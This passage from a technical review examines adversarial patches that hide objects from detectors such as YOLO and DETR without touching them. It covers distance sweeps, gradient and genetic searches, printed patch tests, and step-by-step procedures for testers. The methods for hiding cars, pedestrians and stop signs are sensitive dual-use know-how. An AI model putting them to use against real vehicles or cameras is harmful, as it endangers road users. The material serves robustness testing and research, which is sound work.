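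Success fell with distance for all detectors, but at different rates. Li and Shafto fitted a model for the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Based on the model's distance term alone, widening the gap by 10 percent of the image's side halves the odds of removing a target for YOLOv3 and divides them by about 12 for Cascade R-CNN. The model also has a term for how size and distance interact, so these reductions vary with the size of the region.

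Unlike the Cityscapes sweep, this design keeps the area constant as the gap grows, but it has a selection problem because the researchers discarded any image in which the square did not fit. With a square of 70 percent of the width and a gap of 20 percent, only 10 percent of the width remains for the target, so at that gap the sample is mostly narrow objects near the edge of the picture. If small objects are easier to disturb, as Li and colleagues found, the true decline with distance is steeper than the measured one. The largest gap is also modest, at 128 pixels in a 640-pixel image.

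Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested longer distances with one patch in one indoor scene. They took a patch made for YOLOv3 with Lee and Kolter's method, inserted it digitally at many positions, and recorded the detector's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch lost its effect at a gap of about 400 pixels. Their main camera records frames 1,280 pixels wide, so if YOLOv3 received an image 416 pixels wide, the gap at its input was about 130 pixels. They didn't optimise the patch again for each position, so the result gives the range of that particular patch, and one trained for a distant position might reach farther. Lee and Kolter had already found that their printed patch, when placed at the side of the scene, had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and that it failed on those the detector was most sure of.

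*SwitchPatch* (2025) presents a printed pattern that stays harmless until a second object appears, in this case a traffic cone near a stop sign. The pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 95.5 percent of frames when the cone was within 5 centimetres of the sign, and in 51.5 percent when it was 15 to 20 centimetres away. Because the cone moves and the perturbation does not, these figures measure the range of the trigger rather than that of the perturbation. The number of pixels these distances cover also depends on the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 20 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres spans only 40 pixels.

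None of these sweeps varies distance alone on a detector. A tester can come close with one's own model:

1. Choose the target boxes first, and keep only those with room for the mask at the largest gap. Use the same targets at every gap.

2. Give the mask the same area and shape at every gap, and try several positions around each target.

3. Run a new search for each position, with the same number of steps and no early stop.

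4. Plot the share of targets lost against the gap in pixels at the network's input. Repeat the largest gap with the full mask $M_d$. If the small mask fails there and $M_d$ succeeds, area was the limit and not distance.

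## Searching with gradients, and in front of a camera

A distance sweep needs a strong search at each gap, because a weak search makes any detector look robust. A tester with white-box access can search by following the gradient from a chosen box back to the pixels in the mask. Most published attacks from outside the object work this way and differ mainly in the quantity they try to lower. Few have been tested in front of a camera.

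### The search step by step

1. Fix the mask $M$ and take the target boxes from the clean prediction. Fill the mask with the original pixels if the perturbation is to be faint, or with black or random pixels for a visible patch.

2. Choose a loss $L$, a single number that falls as the target boxes get worse, and compute it from the raw candidates before non-maximum suppression. Several candidates usually cover the same object, and if the search lowers only the strongest, suppression lets a neighbour take its place. Li and colleagues therefore include every candidate with a score above 0.1 whose IoU with the object's box exceeds 0.5, and they select these candidates again at each step.

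3. Back-propagate from the loss to the pixels, set the gradient to zero outside the mask, and take a small step of size $\alpha$ against it:

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x' - \alpha\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L)\big)$$

4. Clip the values to the range that an image can hold, and for faint noise also to within $\epsilon$ of the original. This belongs inside the loop, so that the search never relies on impossible colours as the original DPatch did.

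5. Run the complete detector, including suppression, and stop when the target boxes are gone or the search reaches a set limit. Keep the best image so far, since the last one may be worse. For comparisons between gaps, run every search to the limit.

A single run can get stuck, so Lee and Kolter took the best of five random starts. A loss on the attention scores before the softmax made the corner patch on DETR much stronger, so it is also worth trying on other detectors with attention over the whole image.

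### What each loss can hide

Older YOLO models, including YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, give each candidate an objectness score, which is the probability that it contains an object of any kind, and a probability for each class if it does. The confidence for a class is the product of the two, so an attacker can reduce it by lowering either.

Saha and colleagues lowered only the class probability. Suppose a car's candidate has an objectness of 0.9 and a car probability of 0.95, for a confidence of 0.86. If the patch cuts the car probability to 0.05, the confidence for "car" drops to 0.05. But if "bus" takes up the difference, the detector still returns a box in the right place with a confidence of 0.86. Average precision for cars then falls as if the detector had missed the car, although it only mislabeled it. Saha and colleagues also trained patches to relabel objects deliberately. For each class, they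 took 500 images without that class and trained patches to make the detector assign it to the objects there. Scored against these false labels, the mAP rose from 0 to 18.6.

Lowering the objectness hides an object whatever its class. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), an early study in which people held printed patches in front of their bodies, reports that this loss produced the most effective patches. In the corner patches of Saha and colleagues, it did slightly worse than a loss on the class probability, leaving an mAP of 58.5 after 2,000 steps, compared with 55.4 after 250 steps. Average precision for cats was 71.9 under the objectness loss and 57.3 under the class loss, while for aeroplanes it fell to about 40 under both.

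A common version of the objectness loss takes the highest score in the whole image. This can mislead a tester when the image has several objects, because one that the patch cannot hide keeps the loss high and receives all of the gradient, even if the patch could have hidden others. Summing the scores of the chosen target boxes avoids this. Newer YOLO models such as YOLOv8 have no separate objectness score, and DETR has a "no object" class instead, so for these the tester lowers the highest class score.

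Lee and Kolter used all boxes at once by maximising the detector's training loss for the correct labels. This loss rises when objects disappear, but also when boxes shift or ghost detections appear, so a high loss doesn't prove that distant objects have vanished. They argue that missed objects contribute most to the loss because every grid cell that an object's box overlaps adds to it. Their plots of the raw candidates show that the patch attracted most of the proposed boxes to itself, which probably happened alongside the missed objects. The tester can search with any of these losses, but has to judge success by what happened to each target box.

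### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a small patch can hide objects it does not touch. They attacked YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC 2007 images of 416 by 416 pixels, using a 100-by-100 patch that had its top left corner at pixel (5, 5) and covered 5.8 percent of the image. For each class they kept only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, which left 1,286 of the 2,097 images with people.

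The attack had two versions. The first made a new patch for every image, starting from black, and stopped after 250 steps or once the detector found no object of the attacked class. The second trained one patch per class on half of the images and tested it on the other half. The table gives average precision calculated after false boxes at the patch were removed.

| Class | Clean | Patch made per image | Clean, test half | One patch per class |
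|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 classes | 76.0 | 55.4 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Aeroplane | 75.1 | 40.9 | 79.3 | 29.7 |
| Train | 83.3 | 48.0 | 87.6 | 42.1 |
| Bird | 75.2 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 39.7 |
| Cat | 81.0 | 57.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Car | 79.9 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 60.3 |
| Person | 75.6 | 59.9 | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Dining table | 76.3 | 71.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 |

The patches affected trains and aeroplanes most in both versions. Their predictable surroundings may not explain this, because dining tables also appear in predictable surroundings and the patches barely affected them. The test sets are also small, with 68 aeroplane images in the second version.

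For aeroplanes, trains, birds and cats, a patch shared across all images did more damage than patches made for single images. A single-image patch should be at least as strong, because the search could always choose the shared patch. The two test sets differ, but more likely the single-image search stopped too early. It took at most 250 steps, while the search for the shared aeroplane patch took about 68,000 over its training images. With a longer search, an attacker could probably bring the mean well below 55.4.

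Patch size had a strong effect. With a 75-by-75-pixel patch made for each image, mAP was 66.8, and with a 50-by-50 patch it was 73.8. The shared 50-by-50 patch had almost no effect, with an mAP of 76.5 compared with 76.9 on clean images.

Saha and colleagues also trained shared patches for street scenes from KITTI, again using YOLOv2 trained on PASCAL VOC. They cropped a random square from the middle of each frame to avoid distorting it, and put the patch in the top left corner, where cars and people seldom appear. Average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

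The paper doesn't report the distance between the patch and the object for any of these figures. The patch ended about 105 pixels from the left and top edges, so an object could lie right beside it or 300 pixels away, and the averages include both cases. The paper also describes the attack as not affecting other classes, but its tables give scores only for the class under attack. A tester repeating the experiment should record the distance and the scores for other classes.

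### Faint patches in the background

Li and colleagues kept their changes faint and used the gradient to choose where to put them. Their method groups objects that are close together and starts with three small patches per group. At each step it enlarges a patch in whichever of four directions adds the most gradient, then changes the pixels inside. It stops after 250 steps, when no correct candidate remains, or when the noise becomes too strong.

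The initial patches must be at least a fifth of the object's longest side away from the object. The published algorithm does not repeat this check when patches grow, so a patch could in principle expand towards the object. Reimplementations should check the distance at every enlargement.

They combined three losses. The class loss raises the score of the strongest wrong class for each correct candidate. The shape loss pushes the candidate's predicted position and size away from the true ones. The false-positive loss raises object scores for background candidates that overlap a patch. The table shows how much of the clean mAP each loss removed at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over the five two-stage and eight single-stage detectors.

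| Loss | Two-stage detectors | Single-stage detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 33% | 24% |
| Shape | 30% | 30% |
| False positives | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 43% |

For single-stage detectors, the false-positive loss did the most damage on its own, but it only raises the scores of boxes on the patches. Much of that 38 percent may therefore be false detections there. The class and shape rows are better evidence of a non-local effect.

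The noise limit also differed between detectors. Li and colleagues set it by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how small a change is compared with the full range of pixel values. They used 35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 for single-stage ones, which correspond to typical changes of about 4.5 and 8 levels out of 255. Comparisons across the columns therefore favour the two-stage detectors. Li and colleagues conclude that the shape loss is less effective against two-stage detectors, which refine the boxes later, but the averages for the two groups are equal.

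In a two-stage detector, the attack targets only the first stage. The false-positive loss moves background regions above real objects in that stage's ranking, so a real object could fail to reach the second stage even if its own score had not changed. Li and colleagues show examples of the disturbed ranking but report only mAP, which does not distinguish objects crowded out this way from objects whose own scores fell.

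Their patches worked poorly on detectors other than the one used to compute the gradients. Patches made on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 reduced the mAP of the ResNet-101 version only from 66.0 to 62.0, while patches made on the ResNet-101 version itself reduced it to 36.2. A tester who finds no effective patch on a similar public model has therefore learned little about the detector in use.

### What survives printing and filming

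A camera never reproduces a digital patch exactly. The angle, size and lighting change from frame to frame, and a printer cannot match every colour. The usual remedy is to optimise the average result over many random variations, a method called expectation over transformation. Lee and Kolter write it as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[J\big(h(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y\big)\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $\delta$ into image $x$ after a random transformation $t$, $h$ is the detector, and $J$ is its training loss for the correct labels $y$. They varied the patch's position, its width from 80 to 120 pixels in a 416-pixel image, its brightness by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6, and its rotation by up to 10 degrees in the image plane and 5 degrees about the other axes. Each search ran for 300,000 iterations.

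Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam in natural light, with YOLOv3 running live. Placed beside the objects, the patch made the detector miss them, even when they moved, as long as the patch stayed still. They called this the first physical patch to hide objects without overlapping them. But they show only example frames and don't report the number of trials, the share of frames in which objects disappeared, or the distance between the patch and the objects. The test therefore shows that a printed patch can work, but not how often or from how far away.

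Schack and colleagues tested the same patch in a small indoor scene of household objects. The printed patch still worked when tilted by up to about 40 degrees, but lost its effect when they turned it by more than 20 degrees in the image plane. It also stopped working when bright light overexposed the image, whereas brightness did not affect a digitally inserted patch in the range they tried. Under coloured light, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 (on a scale of 0 to 1) with the printed patch, compared with 0.14 in a digital copy of the scene that they had matched to it as closely as they could. A digital simulation can therefore considerably overstate how well a physical attack works.

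Their patch was normally a quarter of the image's width, or 320 pixels in a 1,280-pixel frame. If they used this size in their distance test, the 400-pixel gap at which the digital patch lost its effect was only 1.25 patch widths.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, compared digital patches with printed copies on five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, filmed from half a metre away. Against Faster R-CNN, they used Robust DPatch, a software implementation of Lee and Kolter's method. The detector's average confidence was 0.98 without a patch, 0.77 with the digital patch and 0.93 with the printed one, so the printed patch had about a quarter of the digital patch's effect. Against YOLOv3, the original DPatch kept about a fifth of its effect when printed, with averages of 0.96, 0.55 and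 0.88 in the same order.

These patches were stickers on the objects, so the figures measure how much printing weakened the attack, not the effect of distance. The search also ran for only 1,000 iterations, and a patch trained for longer might lose less of its effect. But Biton and colleagues used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, and almost every pixel still differed between the digital and printed patches. Even without a patch, 78 percent of pixels changed on average between photographs taken 30 seconds apart in a controlled room.

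Li and colleagues tested their patches, which change pixels by a few levels, only digitally. On camera, patches that faint would have to work despite this noise, so a physical test of a non-local attack should start with a visible patch.

### Strips around a parked car

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around it. The detector is YOLOv3, trained further on overhead images of cars. The roof patch is about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The ground version has three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, along three sides of the car. Another version has strips only on the left and right.

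The search lowers the highest objectness score in the image and adds two penalties, one for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In one setting, the three strips lowered objectness by an average of 33 percent without the second penalty and 79 percent with it at the researchers' usual strength. At 16 times that strength, the patch became almost a single colour and the reduction fell to 47 percent.

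In digital tests without added weather effects, the strips around the car reduced objectness by 86 percent and the roof patch by 73 percent, so Woo and Lee call the strips the stronger attack. By mAP, the roof patch was slightly stronger, lowering the clean score of 56.2 to 6.0, compared with 7.5 for the strips. Woo and Lee's conclusion about simulating rain, snow and fog during training also reverses if the attacks are judged by mAP. Patches trained with weather mostly reduced objectness less, but they gave a lower mAP in all six comparisons.

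Woo and Lee (2026) credit their table of physical results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and the values and total numbers of frames are identical in both papers. The two papers therefore report the same physical experiment.

Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and filmed cars in a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up. They also filmed a car park from a drone at 60 metres, but only with roof patches, because the cars stood too close together for strips. For each car they divided the mean objectness with the patch by the mean without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

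In the street, the roof patches gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34. The strips, tested on cars in the sun, gave 0.43 for a grey car and 0.75 for a white one. The roof patch gave 0.25 and 0.29 when both cars were in the sun. This ranking is the reverse of the one from the digital objectness scores. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on exact alignment with the car, while a roof patch moves with it and stays visible. This is plausible, but neither study tested it by shifting the strips.

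The ratio alone does not determine whether the detector missed the car. If the clean objectness is 0.9, the white car's ratio gives 0.67, which is still a detection at a threshold of 0.5, while the grey car's gives 0.39, which is not. Du and colleagues plotted the share of frames with a detection only for the roof patches. They filmed strips around two stationary cars in sunlight but did not report how often the detector missed either car.

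The position of the strips is the bigger limitation for a test of non-local attacks. They lie on the ground right around the car, and neither paper measures the gap between them and the bounding box, so a slightly loose box could contain part of a strip. The experiment shows that changing an object's immediate surroundings can lower its score in the real world, but it provides no evidence for an effect across a street.

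### Physical tests with a stated gap

In 2022, Doan and colleagues suggested that roadside stickers might affect the detection of a moving vehicle, but they did not test this and did no printing or filming.

The patch sizes that worked digitally suggest how large such a sticker would have to be. Saha and colleagues' patch was 100 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image. A square crop from a KITTI frame is at most about 375 pixels high, so the patch corresponds to about 90 pixels in the original frame. The KITTI camera has a focal length of roughly 720 pixels, so a printed patch would have to be about 2.5 metres wide to cover 90 pixels from 20 metres away, and wider still from farther away. Digital results on DETR suggest that detectors with attention over the whole image may be vulnerable to smaller patches, but there are no equivalent results for printed patches.

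Most recent physical tests place the patch on the target. *AdvScene* (2026) evaluates patches under different viewpoints and surroundings, but its threat model fixes the patch to the target object. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wear the patch, and the attack works best when they are 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car approaches a pedestrian who has a printed sheet on their chest. Over the last 4 metres, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for more than two consecutive seconds, while with a blank sheet its confidence stayed above 0.9.

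In such studies, "distance" usually means distance to the camera. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), average precision under a printed patch recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. This is apparently distance to the camera, and the patch looks smaller from farther away, which explains the trend without any non-local effect. SwitchPatch does report a distance in centimetres between two objects, but it describes the position of the attack's trigger. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 paper on a printed background patch for aerial detectors, which may be the closest recent work to a physical test of a patch placed away from the target.

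None of the physical tests described here reports how often a detector missed an object as a function of the gap to a printed patch. A tester can measure this with modest equipment:

1. Fix the camera and its exposure, and film the target without a patch. Keep only targets that the detector finds in nearly every frame.

2. Mount the printed patch on a board beside the target, at the same distance from the camera. Film at least a few hundred frames, then move the board sideways in equal steps and repeat. At each position, also film a blank board of the same size.

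3. In every frame, measure the gap from the edge of the board to the target's clean box, in pixels at the network's input. Discard positions where the board's shadow or reflection falls on the target, since the target's own pixels have then changed.

4. For each position, report the share of frames in which the target has no box, with the patch and with the blank board.

5. Paste the digital patch into the clean frames at the same positions and sizes, and compute the same share. If the digital patch works at a gap where the printed one fails, the loss comes from printing and filming. If both fail, try a new digital search for that position before concluding that the gap is too large.

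## Searching without gradients

A tester often cannot compute gradients. The detector may run inside a camera or behind a vendor's web service and return only boxes, with or without confidences. Even a tester who has the model file may want the test to include steps such as image compression and non-maximum suppression, which provide little useful gradient information. A search without gradients changes the image, runs the complete system and scores the output, but it needs many more runs than a gradient search.

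Doan and colleagues used such a search to look for perturbations that are faint, damaging and far from every object. These aims conflict because noise usually does less damage when it is fainter or farther from the objects. An almost invisible change that shifts one box is not simply better or worse than a visible change that removes three cars, and both are worth knowing about.

### The trouble with a single score

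The obvious way to handle several aims is to combine them in one score. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) does this with a genetic algorithm, which works on a whole population of candidates at once. It scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the detector's average confidence, the share of pixels changed and the overall size of the change. The weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Whenever the search stalls for ten rounds, the algorithm raises the weight on confidence by 5 percent and lowers the other two by 5 percent.

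The search ends with one image, and which image depends on the weights. Srinivas and Deb (1994) made this objection to weighted sums in general. Take four perturbations, where lower is better in both columns:

| Perturbation | Noise strength | Share of the clean prediction that survives |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.9 |
| Q | 2 | 0.8 |
| R | 6 | 0.3 |
| S | 10 | 0.1 |

Dividing the noise strength by 10 puts both columns on a similar scale. With equal weights, R has the lowest sum, 0.9. Doubling the weight on noise gives P the lowest sum, and tripling the weight on survival gives S the lowest. No choice of weights gives Q the lowest sum, because on a plot it lies just above the straight line from P to R. But Q may be what the tester wants if people notice noise only above a strength of 2.

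### Pareto front, rank and crowding distance

The alternative is to keep every perturbation that represents a sensible trade-off. Write each aim as a number $f_i$ to be made small, with a minus sign in front of the distance. Perturbation $a$ dominates perturbation $b$ if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one:

$$f_i(a) \le f_i(b)\ \text{ for all } i, \qquad f_i(a) < f_i(b)\ \text{ for at least one } i$$

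The Pareto front is the set of perturbations that no other perturbation dominates. P, Q, R and S are all on it, because each step down the table adds both damage and noise. If we add a perturbation T with a noise strength of 7 and a surviving share of 0.4, it is not on the front, because R is better on both counts. Perturbations on the front have Pareto rank 1. Those that would be on the front if the rank 1 perturbations were removed, such as T, have rank 2, and so on.

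Adding distance as a third aim can put T on the front. If T lies 200 pixels from the nearest object and the others lie 100 pixels away, nothing dominates T any longer. Each added aim makes it easier for a perturbation to be best at some mixture of the aims, so a population soon consists largely of rank 1 perturbations, and rank no longer distinguishes them.

Crowding distance then decides which to keep. For each aim, sort the perturbations of one rank and take the gap between the two neighbours on either side, divided by the full range of values. The crowding distance is the sum over the aims:

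$$c_j = \sum_i \frac{f_i(\text{next}) - f_i(\text{previous})}{f_i^{\max} - f_i^{\min}}$$

For the four points, Q has the neighbours P and R, so its crowding distance is (6 − 1)/9 + (0.9 − 0.3)/0.8 ≈ 1.31. R has the neighbours Q and S, so its crowding distance is (10 − 2)/9 + (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 1.76. P and S are at the ends and get an infinite value, so they always stay. If there is room for only three, Q is dropped because P is so close to it. Crowding distance keeps the survivors spread out along the front but does not measure their quality, so it can discard the perturbation a tester would have picked.

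### The genetic search of Doan and colleagues

Doan and colleagues used NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, built from these two measures. For one image, it runs as follows:

1. Create 101 starting perturbations. Each is an array as large as the image, with one number for every colour value. Doan and colleagues call this array a mask, which is easy to confuse with the perturbation mask.

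2. Add each perturbation to the image, run the detector, and compute three scores: the strength of the noise, the damage to the clean prediction, and the distance score with its averaging over pixels.

3. Choose parents, preferring a lower rank and, at equal rank, a larger crowding distance.

4. Make children by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and by four kinds of mutation, which alter a perturbation at random.

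5. Pool parents and children, keep the best 101 by rank and then by crowding distance, and return to step 2. Stop after 100 rounds.

Pooling the generations in step 5 makes the algorithm "elitist". An unlucky mutation cannot destroy a good perturbation, because the parent is still in the pool. Sorting is fast, since a pool of about 200 perturbations has only some 20,000 pairs to compare. Almost all the time goes into running the detector about 10,000 times per image, which takes a little over three minutes at 20 milliseconds a run.

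Ten thousand runs are few for a genetic search over half of a KITTI image, which has about 230,000 pixels and so about 700,000 colour values to set, whereas a single back-propagation gives a direction for changing every one of those values. The search can find coarse patterns that work, but it has little chance of finding the finely tuned noise that gradient attacks produce.

### Searching against several detectors at once

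A perturbation can exploit a quirk of one trained model that another model of the same design lacks, so Doan and colleagues extend the search to an ensemble of detectors that all see the same altered image. The strength of the noise is the same for every detector, but the search has to compute damage and distance separately for each one and combine the results, because each detector has its own clean prediction.

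A search against several detectors can score a perturbation by the average share of the clean prediction that survives. This average is 0.5 when 0.1 survives in one detector and 0.9 in another, and also when 0.5 survives in both. A tester who wants noise that works on every detector should use the highest surviving share instead, which is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Attacking more detectors also takes more runs, about 250,000 per image for 25 detectors.

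### The comparison of DETR and YOLOv5

The experiment used 25 YOLOv5 models and 25 DETR models, all trained from different random seeds, and 16 images from KITTI. It used the half-image mask, which allows noise only in the right half of the image, and looked for errors in the left half. If every model had its own search on every image, the experiment took 800 searches and about 8 million detector runs, which may be why it used only 16 images.

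DETR's predictions changed more than YOLOv5's, and under fainter noise. In the paper's YOLO example, clearly visible noise on the right of the image had little effect on predictions on the left. Doan and colleagues had expected DETR to be more affected because attention connects all parts of an image directly. They conclude that transformer-based detectors are more susceptible to such remote effects than single-stage detectors like YOLOv5.

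The use of 25 seeds is a strength, because a single DETR could be fragile by chance and few studies of attacks on detectors train even two copies of the same model. But all 50 models are tested on the same 16 street scenes from one dataset, which contain a small number of cars and cyclists in similar positions. This doesn't test whether the results hold for other scenes.

### What the plots leave out

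Each search ends with up to 101 perturbations, but Doan and colleagues show only the best one for each of the three aims, in plots and in selected images. They leave out the trade-offs in between, which are the reason for using NSGA-II. The faintest perturbation is the least informative of the three because an unaltered image has a noise strength of zero, so the winner on this aim may do almost nothing. The most damaging one is likely to be among the strongest.

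Comparing extremes can still be informative. If DETR's most damaging perturbation is both fainter and more damaging than YOLOv5's, it is better for the attacker on both aims, however they are weighted. But the damage to each detector at the same noise strength and distance is missing, so readers cannot tell whether YOLOv5 needs slightly more noise than DETR or many times more.

The search aims to reduce the strength of the noise but sets no limit on it below the full colour range, so some solutions have conspicuous noise. The word "tiny" in the paper's title fits only some of the results.

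The half-image mask also mixes near and far effects. The results are not sorted by the distance between each lost box and the midline, so they cannot show that influence crosses the scene.

### Is attention the cause?

Besides attention, DETR and YOLOv5 differ in their feature extractors, training losses and input sizes, and only YOLOv5 finishes with non-maximum suppression. Using different seeds changes none of this. Confidence matters too, because a detector whose boxes score just above the threshold loses them more easily than one whose boxes score well above it, whatever its architecture. A convincing test of attention's role would restore DETR's clean tokens under the noise and check whether the lost boxes return. Lovisotto and colleagues used this method to trace the effect of their corner patch to a single token.

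Their patch, which hid almost every object from one version of DETR, is the best evidence for the conclusion. Convolutional detectors are also vulnerable to corner patches, but the one that Saha and colleagues used on YOLOv2 covered a much larger share of the image and did less damage.

The search method could have tilted the comparison. Gradient-free searches may work better on one kind of network, and attacks designed for convolutional detectors are much less effective on detection transformers, according to *Corrupting Attention*. Lovisotto and colleagues have the most useful measurement of this. On the same 1,000 photographs, they ran Patch-RS, a random search that sees only the model's outputs, next to their gradient attacks, all with a 16-by-16 patch in the top left corner:

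| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Random search | Best gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.0 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 82.0 | 57.3 | 13.1 |

In all three models, the random search found less than half of the damage that gradients did, but it put the models in the right order. ViT-B lost 35 points and ResNet-50 lost 10, against 85 and 32 with gradients. If a genetic search behaves similarly on detectors, it would understate DETR's weakness, and the difference that Doan and colleagues saw would be real but too small. This is a guess based on classifiers and a different search, but it favours their conclusion.

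### Evidence in the other direction

Several black-box attacks have been less effective against transformers. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared RT-DETR, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, and found RT-DETR the most robust both in single-step tests and against their full attack. The full attack starts from the same minimal sets of pixels as those tests. It tries adding noise to the part of a set outside the box, the part inside, or the whole set, and keeps whichever succeeds with the least change. It can run using only the detector's labels and boxes.

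This contradicts a general claim that transformers are more vulnerable to attack, but the comparison is uneven. The test used the smallest version of YOLOv11 and a large version of RT-DETR. RT-DETR was also far more confident. 84 percent of its detections had a confidence above 0.91, compared with 24 percent for YOLOv11, so its confidence had to drop much further before its detections disappeared. The researchers found that successful attacks generally needed more noise as confidence rose. They used only images with a single detection for the main experiments, and the results for the full attack don't separate noise outside the box from noise inside it.

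In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) attacked three detectors with a visible patch. Using only the detector's outputs, their method tries several randomly altered copies of the patch in each round and changes the patch to be more like the copies that lowered the confidence most. It also chooses where to place the patch and enlarges it when progress stalls. The attack suppressed the most confident class in 77.5 percent of images for YOLOv5, 89.7 percent for Faster R-CNN and 59.1 percent for YOLOS, a transformer.

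Here the transformer held up best, but the patch was free to cover the object. The rule for choosing the patch's location considers how close each candidate is to the nearest object and is meant to favour places that contain objects. Without the rule, success on YOLOv5 was about the same, at 78.9 percent, so some patches may well have worked from the background, though the paper doesn't report how many. The figure for Faster R-CNN is also doubtful, because an attack succeeds only if confidence drops by at least 0.25, yet the results list a drop of 0.075 for a detector that supposedly failed on nine images in ten. I would put little weight on the ranking of the two convolutional detectors.

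McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared DETR with Faster R-CNN. Their search succeeded on all ten images in all five runs for both detectors, although success meant only that no box kept a confidence above 0.9. Compared with an older genetic attack, their search reduced the size of the noise by 31 percent on Faster R-CNN and not at all on DETR. They read this as a sign that attacks on DETR leave less room for making the noise fainter. This result compares the two searches on each detector, so it doesn't show which detector needs less noise.

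These results are compatible with those of Doan and colleagues. Noise on or near an object tests how well a detector copes with damage to the object itself, while noise on the far side of the image tests whether the rest of the scene can mislead it. Attention may help with nearby noise, because the detector can draw on the rest of the scene. On present evidence, detectors with full attention, like DETR, are probably more exposed to distant changes than convolutional detectors of similar accuracy. This evidence doesn't cover all transformers, since deformable attention removes the mechanism behind the corner patch. Recent YOLO models also contain attention, so the categories "transformer" and "YOLO" now overlap.

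### Newer searches and where they look

No replication of the experiment on KITTI seems to have appeared by December 2026, but the search method is widely used. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) uses Pareto dominance and crowding distance to test networks that steer robots, trading the size of the steering error against the number of changed pixels. Recent searches on detectors concentrate on the objects.

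*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these studies. It tests three YOLOv11 models that find screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. The search uses NSGA-II, as Doan and colleagues did, but each perturbation is a single soft-edged coloured spot described by seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, one for how quickly it fades, and three for the change in each colour, up to 48 levels. The search kept 40 perturbations for 500 rounds, or 20,000 detector runs per image, a number chosen after a pilot study. Doan and colleagues ran 100 rounds to search over hundreds of thousands of values.

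They also ran a random search with the same number of detector runs and repeated everything ten times. On the weakest model, 26.3 percent of the perturbations from NSGA-II caused an error, compared with 9.9 percent from random search. On the strongest model, the figures were 10.4 and 1.5 percent. Doan and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the damage to DETR required a genetic search rather than just any noise on the right half.

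To compare whole fronts, Isaku and colleagues used the hypervolume, the volume of the region that a set of perturbations dominates, up to a fixed worst point. A larger hypervolume means a better set of trade-offs for the attacker. In the example with P, Q, R and S, with noise divided by 10 and the worst point at 1 on both axes, it is an area of 0.37, or 0.33 without Q. The comparison between DETR and YOLOv5 does not include a measure of this kind.

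But the centre of each spot had to lie within 5 pixels of an annotated box, so the experiment tests local changes. *ColorFD* (2026), a black-box attack on detectors for aerial images, likewise starts from the object's box and slides coloured patches across it to find the most sensitive regions. Navaratnarajah and colleagues separate pixels outside the box from those inside, but a pixel outside may be right next to the edge. None of these searches sets a gap between the changed pixels and the box and then varies it, so the 2022 experiment remains the main black-box test of distance on detectors.

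### Running such a search

A tester can keep the useful parts of the method and avoid most of its problems:

1. Make distance a rule and not an aim. Fix the gap, allow changes only in the perturbation mask beyond it, and run a separate search for each gap. This removes the unreliable distance score and leaves two aims, so the front is a curve that fits on one plot.

2. Describe the noise with few numbers, such as the positions, sizes and colours of a handful of spots. Cut the spots off at the edge of the mask, since a soft edge can reach past it.

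3. Start part of the population from noise computed with gradients on a similar public detector. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022), which used this trick in a genetic search, reports about a thousand times fewer detector runs than earlier black-box attacks. Fill the rest at random, because background patches in particular often fail to transfer between detectors.

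4. Run a random search with the same number of detector runs, and repeat both at least ten times. Record the hypervolume after every round. If it is still rising at the end, the search stopped too early.

5. Compare detectors at the same noise strength and the same gap, using target boxes whose clean confidences are similar. Keep the whole final population, so that someone with a different limit on visible noise can read off the damage at that limit.

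## Recording the errors and ruling out artefacts

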